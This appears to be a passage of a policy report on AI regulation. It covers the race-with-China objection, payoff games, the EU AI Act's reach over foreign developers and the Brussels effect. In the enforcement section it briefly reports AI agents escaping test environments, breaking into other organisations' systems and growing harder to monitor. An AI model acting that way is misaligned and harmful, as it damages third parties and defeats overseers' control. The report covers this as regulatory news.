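# Reciprocal, conditional and extraterritorial AI rules as answers to the race argument

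## The unilateral-handicap objection and the designs meant to answer it

The unilateral-handicap objection holds that a country that acts alone in regulating artificial intelligence (AI) harms itself without removing the danger, because its rivals keep developing the technology. Politicians and firms raise it against many kinds of rules, including requirements to test models before release or report accidents, and outright limits on how fast developers may go. In American debates, the rival is nearly always China.

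The argument that regulation would cost the United States its lead over China predates chatbots. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter essay from Navigating AI Risks, cites Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg, who told Congress at a data privacy hearing that American firms needed room to work on facial recognition or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". By September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was applying the same reasoning to AI development as a whole. He told reporters on 15 September that a moratorium was out of the question because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Two days earlier he had been less categorical about what to do, but had also warned that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate, according to Murphy (2026)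 in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

A world regulator would solve the problem, but the American government does not want one. Johnson rejected a transnational agency in the same remarks, and President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. That leaves designs that one country or a group of countries can adopt without everyone's consent.

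Some designs work through the market. A market-access rule binds anyone who offers a product in a territory, wherever the product was made; the EU AI Act is the main example for AI. Such a rule is one kind of extraterritorial rule, meaning a rule that governs conduct, firms or goods outside the territory of the state that made it. A border adjustment is a charge on imports meant to equal the cost that a domestic rule imposes on domestic producers. A non-party trade restriction is a treaty clause under which members limit trade in the regulated goods with states outside the treaty. Other designs make restraint depend on what rivals do. A conditional pause, for example, is a commitment to stop or slow development that binds only while named others do the same. A government can also pair limits at home with export controls, which require a licence before specified goods, software or technology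 go abroad, so that rivals cannot buy the means to overtake it. American controls on AI chips are the existing example of such export controls.

### Four versions of the objection

In its strongest form, the objection is that a country that passes a rule slowing its own developers would lose customers and investment to foreign developers the rule does not cover, and some domestic developers would move abroad. The country would fall behind in a technology that affects military power, and it would still face the same dangerous system, built by somebody less careful. This objection contains four separate claims, and an answer to one may not address the others.

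The cost version of the objection is that rules are unfair to domestic developers, who bear costs that foreign ones escape. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, complained in a January 2025 post that the previous administration's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) quotes the post in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and disputes its implication that Chinese companies are unregulated. China has had AI regulations since March 2022, as Wu recounts in *Techno-Federalism*, and according to Abiri a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by roughly six months. Chinese developers therefore bear costs too, but the Chinese measures of 2023 apply to products for the public and deal in large part with political content, so they are not equivalent to an American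 rule on, say, how a developer trains its next model.

In the relocation version, development moves abroad. This is a form of leakage, in which a regulated activity shifts to places without the rule and the harm moves with it instead of falling. OpenAI told a British consultation in April 2025 that investment "will flow to jurisdictions with regulatory environments that encourage AI development". Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, explain why digital goods are prone to leakage. A car maker that moves its factory must still bring cars through a port, where officials can seize them, whereas a digital service crosses the border at almost no cost. When Google built its library of searchable books, it scanned them in the United States, where it could plead fair use, and then offered the service in Europe, where the scanning might have broken copyright law.

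Yet such evasion is fairly rare, which Lancieri and colleagues attribute partly to governments' ability to extend their laws to follow the activity. American and European competition authorities prosecute price-fixing that raises prices at home, even when the conspirators struck the deal abroad. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act so that American firms could not refuse a warrant by storing data overseas. A firm can move its laboratory but not its customers. It can still withdraw from the market, or share its gains with a low-regulation host, which then has reason to keep its regulation light, as in their example of Ireland's courtship of technology companies.

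The lead version of the objection concerns states. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, and Johnson feared losing it. Treating firms equally does not answer this version, because a Chinese laboratory that works for its own government and never sells to American customers loses nothing under an American rule on sales.

The last version of the objection, residual danger, holds that restraint gives no protection because rivals will build the system anyway. It has the widest appeal because even someone who cares only about safety can hold it. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, answered American calls for a slowdown with "Development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would still restrict systems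 able to exceed their design or rewrite their own goals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that slowing down put his company at a real competitive disadvantage.

### A two-country game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this predicament, the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

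Suppose two countries each decide whether to regulate their developers, and the outcomes have illustrative values. If neither regulates, each gets 1. If both do, each gets 3, since both are safer and neither falls behind. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other, the free-rider, gets 4. Each country does better by not regulating whatever the other does, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if the other regulates and 1 rather than 0 if the other does not. Both governments reason this way, so neither regulates and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had regulated.

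Neither government has to be reckless or doubt the danger for this to happen. The result changes only if someone changes the numbers or the order of moves.

| Payoffs | If the other regulates: regulate / hold off | If the other holds off: regulate / hold off | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | Neither regulates |
| Free-rider's 4 cut to 2 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 1 | Both regulate, or neither does |
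| Lone regulator's 0 raised to 1.5 | 3 / 4 | 1.5 / 1 | One regulates, the other free-rides |
| Both changes together | 3 / 2 | 1.5 / 1 | Both regulate |

Trade measures and export controls reduce the payoff of 4 that a country gets by holding off while its rival regulates. Suppose they cut it to 2. The country now gets 3 by regulating too, so mutual regulation, once in place, lasts. Getting there is harder, because a country that regulates first still gets 0 if the other doesn't follow, against 1 if it also holds off. A world without rules is therefore stable too. Each government's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to regulate. If it puts that chance at p, regulating is worth 3p and holding off is worth 2p + (1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half, so a sensible government waits if p is lower than that.

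A country can remove that exposure by regulating if, and only if, its rival does. It then never ends up with the 0, and the rival gets 3 by regulating or 1 by refusing. The payoff for refusing while the other country regulates is still 4, but the rival can no longer get it, because the first country never regulates alone.

A conditional promise works only if each side can quickly see what the other is doing. A side that cheats unnoticed for a fraction d of the period gets 4 for that fraction and 1 for the rest, or 1 + 3d in total, which is more than the 3 it would get by complying if d is above two-thirds. If trade measures cut the 4 to 2, the cheat gets at most 2, so the promise can work with much slower inspection. Two sides that have each made a conditional promise can also wait for each other indefinitely, so the commitment needs a trigger, a stated event that switches it on or off.

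A market-access rule raises the lone regulator's payoff from 0. If foreign developers must meet the same standard to sell in the regulated market, home firms are at no disadvantage there, and the lone regulator might get 1.5, more than the 1 it would get if neither country regulated. That alone isn't enough, because a country whose rival regulates would still prefer the free-rider's payoff of 4. But a rule that binds foreign sellers normally reduces that payoff too, since the free-rider's firms must pay to comply or give up the sales. If the lone regulator gets 1.5 and the free-rider gets 2, each government does better by regulating whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. This depends on the market being worth enough to foreign firms that they comply instead of leaving.

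### What the game leaves out

The largest omission is harm that crosses borders. The payoffs are based on the assumption that each country can control the danger with its own rule, which is reasonable for a biased hiring tool but not for an engineered pathogen or an AI system that breaks into computers abroad.

To include the danger, suppose unregulated development anywhere lowers both countries' payoffs by h. A country that regulates alone with a market-access rule now gets 1.5 − h. This is still more than the 1 − h it would get by not regulating, so regulating remains the better choice. The rule solves the commercial problem, but both countries still lose h. A foreign developer can comply fully in the regulated market while running a more dangerous model inside its own organisation, a practice known as internal deployment.

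The free-rider also bears h, so its payoff falls from 4 to 4 − h. Once h is above 1, free-riding on a regulator yields less than joining it, even without a trade measure. Chinese experts make roughly this case in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. They argue that the winner of a race cannot escape the risks. This argument works only for governments that believe h is large. The same article reports that President Trump likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen, and a government that shares his view still sees the original payoffs. A large h also doesn't help the country that regulates first, which gets 0 − h, compared with 1 − h if it holds off.

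The payoffs also assume that everyone knows who will win. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that if the United States and China are near parity, each might lose, which lowers the expected value of the race and widens the spread of outcomes. Jointly calling it off then looks better than the fixed 4 suggests. The lone regulator's 0 may also be too low if followers depend on the leader. In *America First*, mtslive asks how much of any foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. If the share is high, a slowdown among American laboratories would slow the others too. mtslive calls this speculation and proposes measuring it.

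### Abiri's challenge to the premise

Abiri disputes the race argument's payoffs. He calls the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that this belief makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a durable lead, regulation slows developers substantially, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

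Abiri cites figures showing that the American lead over China has shrunk. In Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of rival models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Abiri's explanation is that costs fall quickly, developers publish many of their models openly, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs.

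Abiri's evidence on whether regulation slows companies down is weaker. British financial firms that tested products in a supervised "sandbox" got authorisation 40% faster than under the regulator's usual process, and the median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Both examples compare good regulation with worse regulation, whereas the objection is about having regulation rather than none. The Ernie Bot delay, which he uses to show that China regulates, also shows that regulation can hold up a product for half a year. He concedes that bad rules do harm, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

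On security, he argues that a country racing without safeguards gives its adversaries the same capabilities months later, through theft or open release, and takes on risks it may be unable to reverse.

The best answer to Abiri starts from his own concession that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. People who expect AI systems to take over the work of building their successors foresee something like that, since they think a few months' head start would compound. The lead may also be more secure than test scores suggest. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some support comes from China too. Thorbecke reports in *What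 happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that in autumn 2026 Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks that American firms were debating. This is only one executive's impression, but it is more than a year newer than Abiri's figures.

The faster capabilities spread, the weaker the objection that a country loses its lead by acting alone, and the stronger the objection that the danger remains because rivals build the system anyway. If rivals need only months to catch up, a country that stops alone delays the dangerous system by only months. Abiri partly concedes this when he calls for "early, verifiable constraints", since verification matters only when others have accepted constraints too. One of his precedents, the Chemical Weapons Convention, binds its members jointly. He makes a good case that testing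 and disclosure duties burden a country less than politicians claim. His case is much weaker for a halt to development, which is what Johnson was talking about.

### Six tests

The designs differ in which payoff they change and how reliably they change it. Six questions help compare them, and a design that does well on one often does badly on another. For example, a rule strong enough to change outsiders' behavior also gives them more reason to retaliate.

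1. Equal burden: do foreign developers bear the same cost as domestic ones? A rule on sales can achieve this inside the regulated market and still leave home firms at a disadvantage in third countries.
2. Leverage over outsiders: what does a country or firm lose by staying out, and can it get the same thing elsewhere? Access to a large market is one source of leverage, control of a scarce input another.
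3. Verifiability: can anyone outside the firm, or outside the country, detect a breach before the cheat has profited from it? Abiri notes that advanced AI development takes place inside commercial clouds, where monitoring is very hard.
4. Exposure to retaliation: can outsiders answer with tariffs, bans or extraterritorial rules of their own? Lancieri and colleagues warn that overlapping claims raise costs and can split the world into separate markets.
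5. Coverage of the danger: does the rule reach the conduct that causes the harm? If the harm can come from training or internal deployment, a duty that begins at the point of sale starts too late.
6. Speed: does the design take effect before rivals catch up or the harm occurs? On Abiri's figures a large gap on a standard test all but closed within a year, which is less time than most treaties need to come into force.

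## How the EU AI Act binds foreign developers who sell in Europe

Most duties under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, come from selling a product in Europe, wherever the seller built it. Developers in Seattle, Hangzhou and Paris that offer the same model to Europeans therefore have the same duties, while a developer that keeps its products and their output out of Europe has almost none.

### Whom Article 2 covers

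The Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and go into many products. A system is a finished tool, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and often contains another company's model.

Article 2 sets the Act's territorial reach. It covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the provider has no office there (Future of Life Institute, *Article 2*, an annotated copy of the amended text). A provider is anyone who develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under their own name, whether for money or free of charge.

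Placing on the market means making a product available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. According to the law firm Freshfields, examples given by the European Commission, the EU's executive, include selling access to a model through an API (an interface through which customers' software calls the model), offering it on a cloud service, and posting it in a public repository. A developer therefore can't avoid the Act by giving a model away as part of its business.

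The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies the Act to models inside AI systems. It also includes models that a firm uses internally for processes essential to a service it sells, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. When another company builds the model into its own product, the original developer stays responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. These readings come from Commission guidelines, which the law firm Slaughter and May describes as non-binding, though they will guide enforcement, so a court could read the Act more narrowly.

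Article 2 also covers providers and deployers abroad if people in the EU use their system's output, even if they sell nothing in Europe. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in a professional capacity. For example, a company in Manila might run a CV-screening program for an employer in Lisbon and email back a ranking of the candidates. The Act covers the company because the employer uses the ranking in Portugal, even though the program never leaves Manila. Without this clause, a European firm could avoid the rules by sending the work to a contractor overseas.

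The clause on output covers AI systems but not models. If the Manila company built its program on a model whose developer stays out of Europe, the clause applies only to the Manila company. Even then it would have little effect for now, since most duties for such high-risk uses start only in December 2027.

Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as most research and testing before release.

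### What a model provider must do

The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps of a computation) to train it and if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Article 53 sets the duties for all providers of such models:

- to keep technical documentation on the model and give it to the authorities on request;
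- to give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used in training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission. Article 55 also requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, to assess and reduce the systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency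 requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (EU Reporter, 2025), so an older model can stay on sale for two years without the paperwork that a new competitor needs.

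The duty to test a model leaves a lot open, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers who sign and follow it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Meta refused to sign. Refusing does not remove any of the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the company must then convince the regulator that it meets them some other way.

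### An American and a Chinese model under the same duties

Suppose a company in Seattle develops a model called Cascade and one in Hangzhou develops a model called Lotus. Both models take 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, and both come out in 2027. The Seattle company sells access to Cascade through an API. The Hangzhou company lets anyone download Lotus free from a public repository and earns money from a hosted version.

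Cascade comes onto the EU market when the API opens to European customers, and Lotus when Europeans can download it. Neither company is based in the EU, so each must appoint an authorised representative there, a person or firm that deals with the regulator on its behalf. Each must also write the documentation and publish a summary of its training data. The Hangzhou company cannot use the open-source exemption because Lotus is above the systemic-risk threshold. Both companies must therefore test for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents, and they face the same maximum fine.

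If Lotus had taken only 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, the presumption of systemic risk would not apply. The Hangzhou company would escape the testing duties and, thanks to its open licence, most of the documentation duties. The Seattle company could get the same relief by training a model with the same amount of compute and releasing it in the same way, because these duties depend on training compute and the form of release, not on the developer's nationality.

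Either company could also refuse to serve Europe. If the Hangzhou company clearly barred distribution and use in the EU, and a Munich firm built Lotus into a product for German customers anyway, the Munich firm would be treated as the model's provider. Modifying a model rarely makes a firm a provider. Under the guidelines, it does so only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Lotus, that third would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Freshfields adds that a modifier who can neither find out nor estimate the original figure should use a third of the relevant threshold instead.

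Equal duties don't guarantee equal enforcement. A Seattle company with European subsidiaries and thousands of paying customers has a lot to lose by defying the Commission. A Hangzhou company with free downloads and hardly any European revenue has much less to lose, and even if it obeyed an order to withdraw Lotus, copies already downloaded would keep working. An American start-up with free downloads and no European assets would be just as hard to punish. But if Chinese developers rely more on open release than American ones do, a formally neutral rule will in practice bind Americans more tightly.

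### What the Commission can do to a provider

The Commission's AI Office alone can enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A foreign developer therefore deals with one regulator instead of 27 national ones. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did.

The Commission normally starts by asking for documents under Article 91. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*) sets out how a provider must grant access to the model and how the Commission picks independent experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to correct a problem, and it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it taken off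 the market.

Article 101 caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, while one with €50 million could pay up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

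The 7% ceiling often cited in accounts of the Act applies to prohibited practices, such as social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the limit for these practices as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A developer that fails to document its model or test it for dangerous capabilities faces the 3% limit instead.

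The power to restrict a model gives the Commission leverage that a fine alone would not. A rich company might accept a fine as a business expense, but it can't pay to keep selling a model that the Commission has ordered off the market. The power has no effect on a company that was willing to leave the EU market anyway.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, but sources disagree about the date. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The earlier date is much more plausible because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests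 had gone out that week.

The Commission sent two sets of questions. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The other asked about copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published the required summary or had ignored informal inquiries. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, while *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives the same number for requests about safety, security and training together. These reports may be consistent, since Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received *additional* questions. In that case, more than 30 companies received a request, and a smaller group had to answer both sets.

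Borak cites a Commission spokesman who said the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. This is the best evidence so far that the Commission applies the rules regardless of where developers are based. Chinese developers were probably among the Asian recipients, but a breakdown by continent doesn't prove it.

It is also unclear how much legal force the first letters had. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv says companies are legally obliged to answer, but that the Commission must send a second request before it can fine them for not answering. Mondaq and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, both treat a refusal as punishable in itself. The question has not mattered yet. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in November that all the companies had replied,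 according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

The Commission took its next formal step on 6 November, when it sent further questions to two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. AI agents from both companies had escaped from test environments during the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

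In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Virkkunen was more cautious in November. She told reporters in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that it is "also possible" to open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Up to late November, the only formal steps against model providers were therefore requests for information, and the powers to evaluate, restrict and fine remained unused.

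An American critic could object that the Commission sent its November questions to only two companies, both American. The Commission was most likely following up on known break-ins, but Virkkunen also acknowledged incidents at other companies, and the choice would be easier to defend if the Commission explained why it picked those two.

She also admitted that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, even though the Act obliges providers to report them. In her view, the companies themselves don't always know what their agents are doing. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other civil-society groups point to the same weakness, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, which would take staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does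 the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, which found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Weak verification affects fairness as well as safety. If the AI Office can only read what companies send it, a careless developer can submit a well-written document without paying for the real tests that a careful developer runs. American companies with large European businesses are more likely to be careful, because they have more to lose if the Commission catches them in a false declaration.

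### Does the Act handicap American firms?

Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's compliance costs and potential fines, while their Chinese rivals spend the money they save on catching up. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington.

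Her figures measure American companies' exposure rather than their compliance spending. American chatbots get more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones get 0.03%. In Germany, more than 76% of the companies that use AI rely on American models, while 2% rely on the Chinese model family DeepSeek and 1% on Qwen, another Chinese family. Seven of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold are American, and one is European.

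By these numbers, American companies will pay most of the total cost. The same would be true of any European rule on chatbots, because American companies sell most of them. Nagrath herself writes that the Act binds providers worldwide whose products reach users in the EU, so a Chinese company that won a tenth of the European market would take on the same duties.

Relative to sales, the burden may even be heavier for Chinese companies. Much of the cost of documenting and testing a model is the same however many customers it has. If that cost were €10 million, it would be 1% of sales for a company with European sales of €1 billion, but 50% for one with European sales of €20 million. Such a cost protects large sellers, which in Europe are American, from smaller competitors.

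Relative to European turnover, the maximum fine is larger for companies that earn a smaller share of their turnover in Europe. This creates a similar problem for Nagrath's argument that basing the ceiling on worldwide turnover disadvantages American companies because of their global footprint. For a company large enough for the 3% rule to apply, the maximum fine as a proportion of its European turnover is 0.03/*s*, where *s* is the share of its turnover that comes from Europe. A company that earns a quarter of its turnover in Europe risks 12% of its European turnover, while one that earns 1% there risks 300%. A Chinese company that sells mainly at home is in the second position, so it has the stronger reason to stay out of Europe.

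Her example is Microsoft, which had a turnover of $281.7 billion in the 2025 financial year and a projected $13 billion a year from AI. She cites the 7% ceiling on fines, about $19.7 billion for Microsoft, to show that a fine can far exceed the revenue from the AI product concerned. For a breach of the duties on general-purpose models, the ceiling is 3%, or about $8.5 billion. That is less than Microsoft's AI revenue, but it could still exceed the revenue from models alone, since the $13 billion includes infrastructure. She is right that a diversified company risks money it earned elsewhere, and this also applies to Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer that develops Qwen.

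Part of the burden she describes is also still to come, because most of the requirements for high-risk systems, which she notes are the strictest, have yet to take effect. These systems include those used in areas such as policing and health care.

Her best argument is that a Chinese developer with no European customers pays nothing under the Act and can put all its money into competing with American companies in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. How much this matters depends on what compliance involves. Writing a report for the AI Office doesn't make it more expensive to serve a customer in Nairobi, and a company will pay for the report only if the European market is worth more than the report costs. But the report still takes money and engineers' time, and a safety test that delays a model's release everywhere reduces sales everywhere. Without figures for actual spending, nobody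 can say whether the handicap is serious or negligible.

The same argument applies with more force to Europe's own developers, who are the subject of the unilateral-handicap objection. Unlike an American company, a French one would have to give up its home market to leave Europe. The Act protects the French company from unregulated competition in the EU, but in a market such as Brazil it may face Chinese rivals that have never had to comply.

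### China's rule on services to the public

Nagrath's claim that Chinese companies face no comparable burden also leaves out China's own rules. The main ones for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Like the AI Act, they apply based on where the customers are. Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to offer services to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

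Article 17 of the Chinese measures requires a service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under Article 20, the Cyberspace Administration can have other bodies take "technical measures" against services from abroad that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. The European Commission can fine a foreign provider and keep it under supervision, whereas the Chinese measures put more weight on keeping it out.

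The Chinese measures have a narrower trigger than the AI Act because they cover only services offered to the public. If the Hangzhou company sold Lotus only to factories, for scheduling their machines, the exemption in Article 2 of the measures would probably cover it. Selling the same model to factories in Bavaria would place it on the EU market and subject the company to all the duties for systemic-risk models. The Chinese measures also concentrate on political content, with a duty to keep output in line with "core socialist values", so complying with them does little to prepare a developer for Article 55 of the AI Act.

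Neither trigger reaches a laboratory that works only for the Chinese government.

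## Whether EU rules change how AI is built and governed elsewhere

A developer that has to test a model before selling it in Europe may find it simplest to sell the tested model everywhere. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this kind of influence the Brussels effect. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules worldwide, and de jure when other states copy those rules into their own laws.

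The usual example of an EU rule changing practice elsewhere is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding that 58% of popular websites offered Americans two GDPR rights, to have their data erased and to take it to another service, although no US federal law required this.

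Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* also counts a law's direct application to foreign companies as a Brussels effect. But an American company that follows the AI Act for its German customers is only obeying the law. It is harder to know whether the company will also follow the Act for its customers in Brazil, where the Act doesn't require it.

### Bradford's five conditions applied to AI models

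Bradford expects the effect when the EU has a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules, consumers cannot move out of the rules' reach, and it is costly to make different versions of the product for different markets.

The EU has about 450 million consumers, according to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, and Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the world AI market at 15% or more. The condition holds for American developers, who would lose a lot by leaving the EU market, but mostly fails for Chinese developers, who would lose very little.

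A capable regulator can write workable rules and punish companies that break them. Under the GDPR, European authorities issued about 91 fines in the first year and 990 by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million against Amazon. Yet the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found in 2021 that 98% of major cases referred to Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, were still unresolved. The AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models, so cases about them don't have to go through Ireland. But the office is short of staff and has barely used its powers.

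EU rules can only change conduct abroad if they demand more than the rules there. They easily meet this condition in the United States, which has no general federal law on AI. But Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds the AI Act very procedural and open-ended. A company can adopt a European procedure for assessing risk in all its markets and still decide for itself, in most cases, how much risk is acceptable.

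Consumers satisfy the fourth condition because they won't leave the EU to use a different chatbot. Businesses can move more easily, though the Act's clause on output covers some of the work they send abroad. Developers have the most freedom because they can launch a product elsewhere first, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected some to do so.

The fifth condition, the cost of splitting the product, depends on which part of an AI product the rule affects.

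### Changes that are costly to confine to Europe

Siegmann and Anderljung express the company's choice as a comparison of profits outside the EU. In a simplified form, which leaves out the cost of complying with other countries' rules, a company sells its EU-compliant version everywhere if

*C* − *V* > *N* − *D*

Here *C* is the revenue outside the EU from the compliant version, and *V* is the cost of extending compliance to customers there. *N* is the revenue outside the EU from a version that ignores the EU rules, and *D* is the cost of building and maintaining that second version.

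Suppose a company would earn €1,000 million outside Europe with a model that ignored the EU rules and €980 million with a compliant one, because some customers dislike the restrictions. Extending compliance outside Europe would cost another €5 million. Selling the compliant model everywhere would then leave €975 million from outside Europe, so the company will keep two versions only if the second costs less than €25 million.

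A change made during training easily exceeds that. If a developer leaves out books whose owners have refused permission, it has to train a second model to use those books for its other customers. Siegmann and Anderljung call this split at a fundamental stage of development "early forking". If another training run cost €100 million, the company would sell one model everywhere. But showing only people in Europe a notice that they are talking to a machine costs almost nothing, so the notice need not spread.

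Some safety work is also hard to confine to one region. When a developer tests whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the result applies in every country where it offers the same model. A developer also gains little by protecting only its European servers from theft, because a thief could copy the same model from a server in Oregon.

Developers can more easily vary what they do after the tests from country to country. A developer that blocks dangerous requests with a filter outside the model can switch the filter off by country, but one that trains the model to refuse such requests would have to maintain two models to do the same. A rule that only requires lower risk lets the developer choose the method, and the cheaper method may protect only Europeans.

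A developer can also release the same model in different markets at different times. It might start selling the model in the United States in March and in Europe in September, after finishing the European paperwork. This doesn't require a second model, so *D* is close to zero and the argument from early forking does not apply.

Companies have used both methods. Apple kept Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, off European iPhones until spring 2025, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence for the versions that can interpret images gave no rights to developers based in the EU, although Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained them. Meta's complaint at the time was about data protection. Both cases show that a company can treat Europe separately when it wants to, but they don't show the effect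 of the AI Act, whose duties for models began only in August 2025. According to an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

### The 2022 forecast and what has happened since

Siegmann and Anderljung's study, published in August 2022, was one of the first detailed forecasts of the Brussels effect for AI. It was based on the Commission's draft of April 2021 and came out three months before ChatGPT. Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the law to influence both company conduct and legislation outside the EU, and their estimates for company conduct varied by type of rule.

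| Type of rule | Forecast of a de facto effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of AI in products such as medical devices and machinery | Likely | Duties not yet in force |
| AI used to hire and manage workers | Plausible | Duties not yet in force |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some, especially if compliance requires early forking | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Some effect, probably weak | Duties began in August 2026 |
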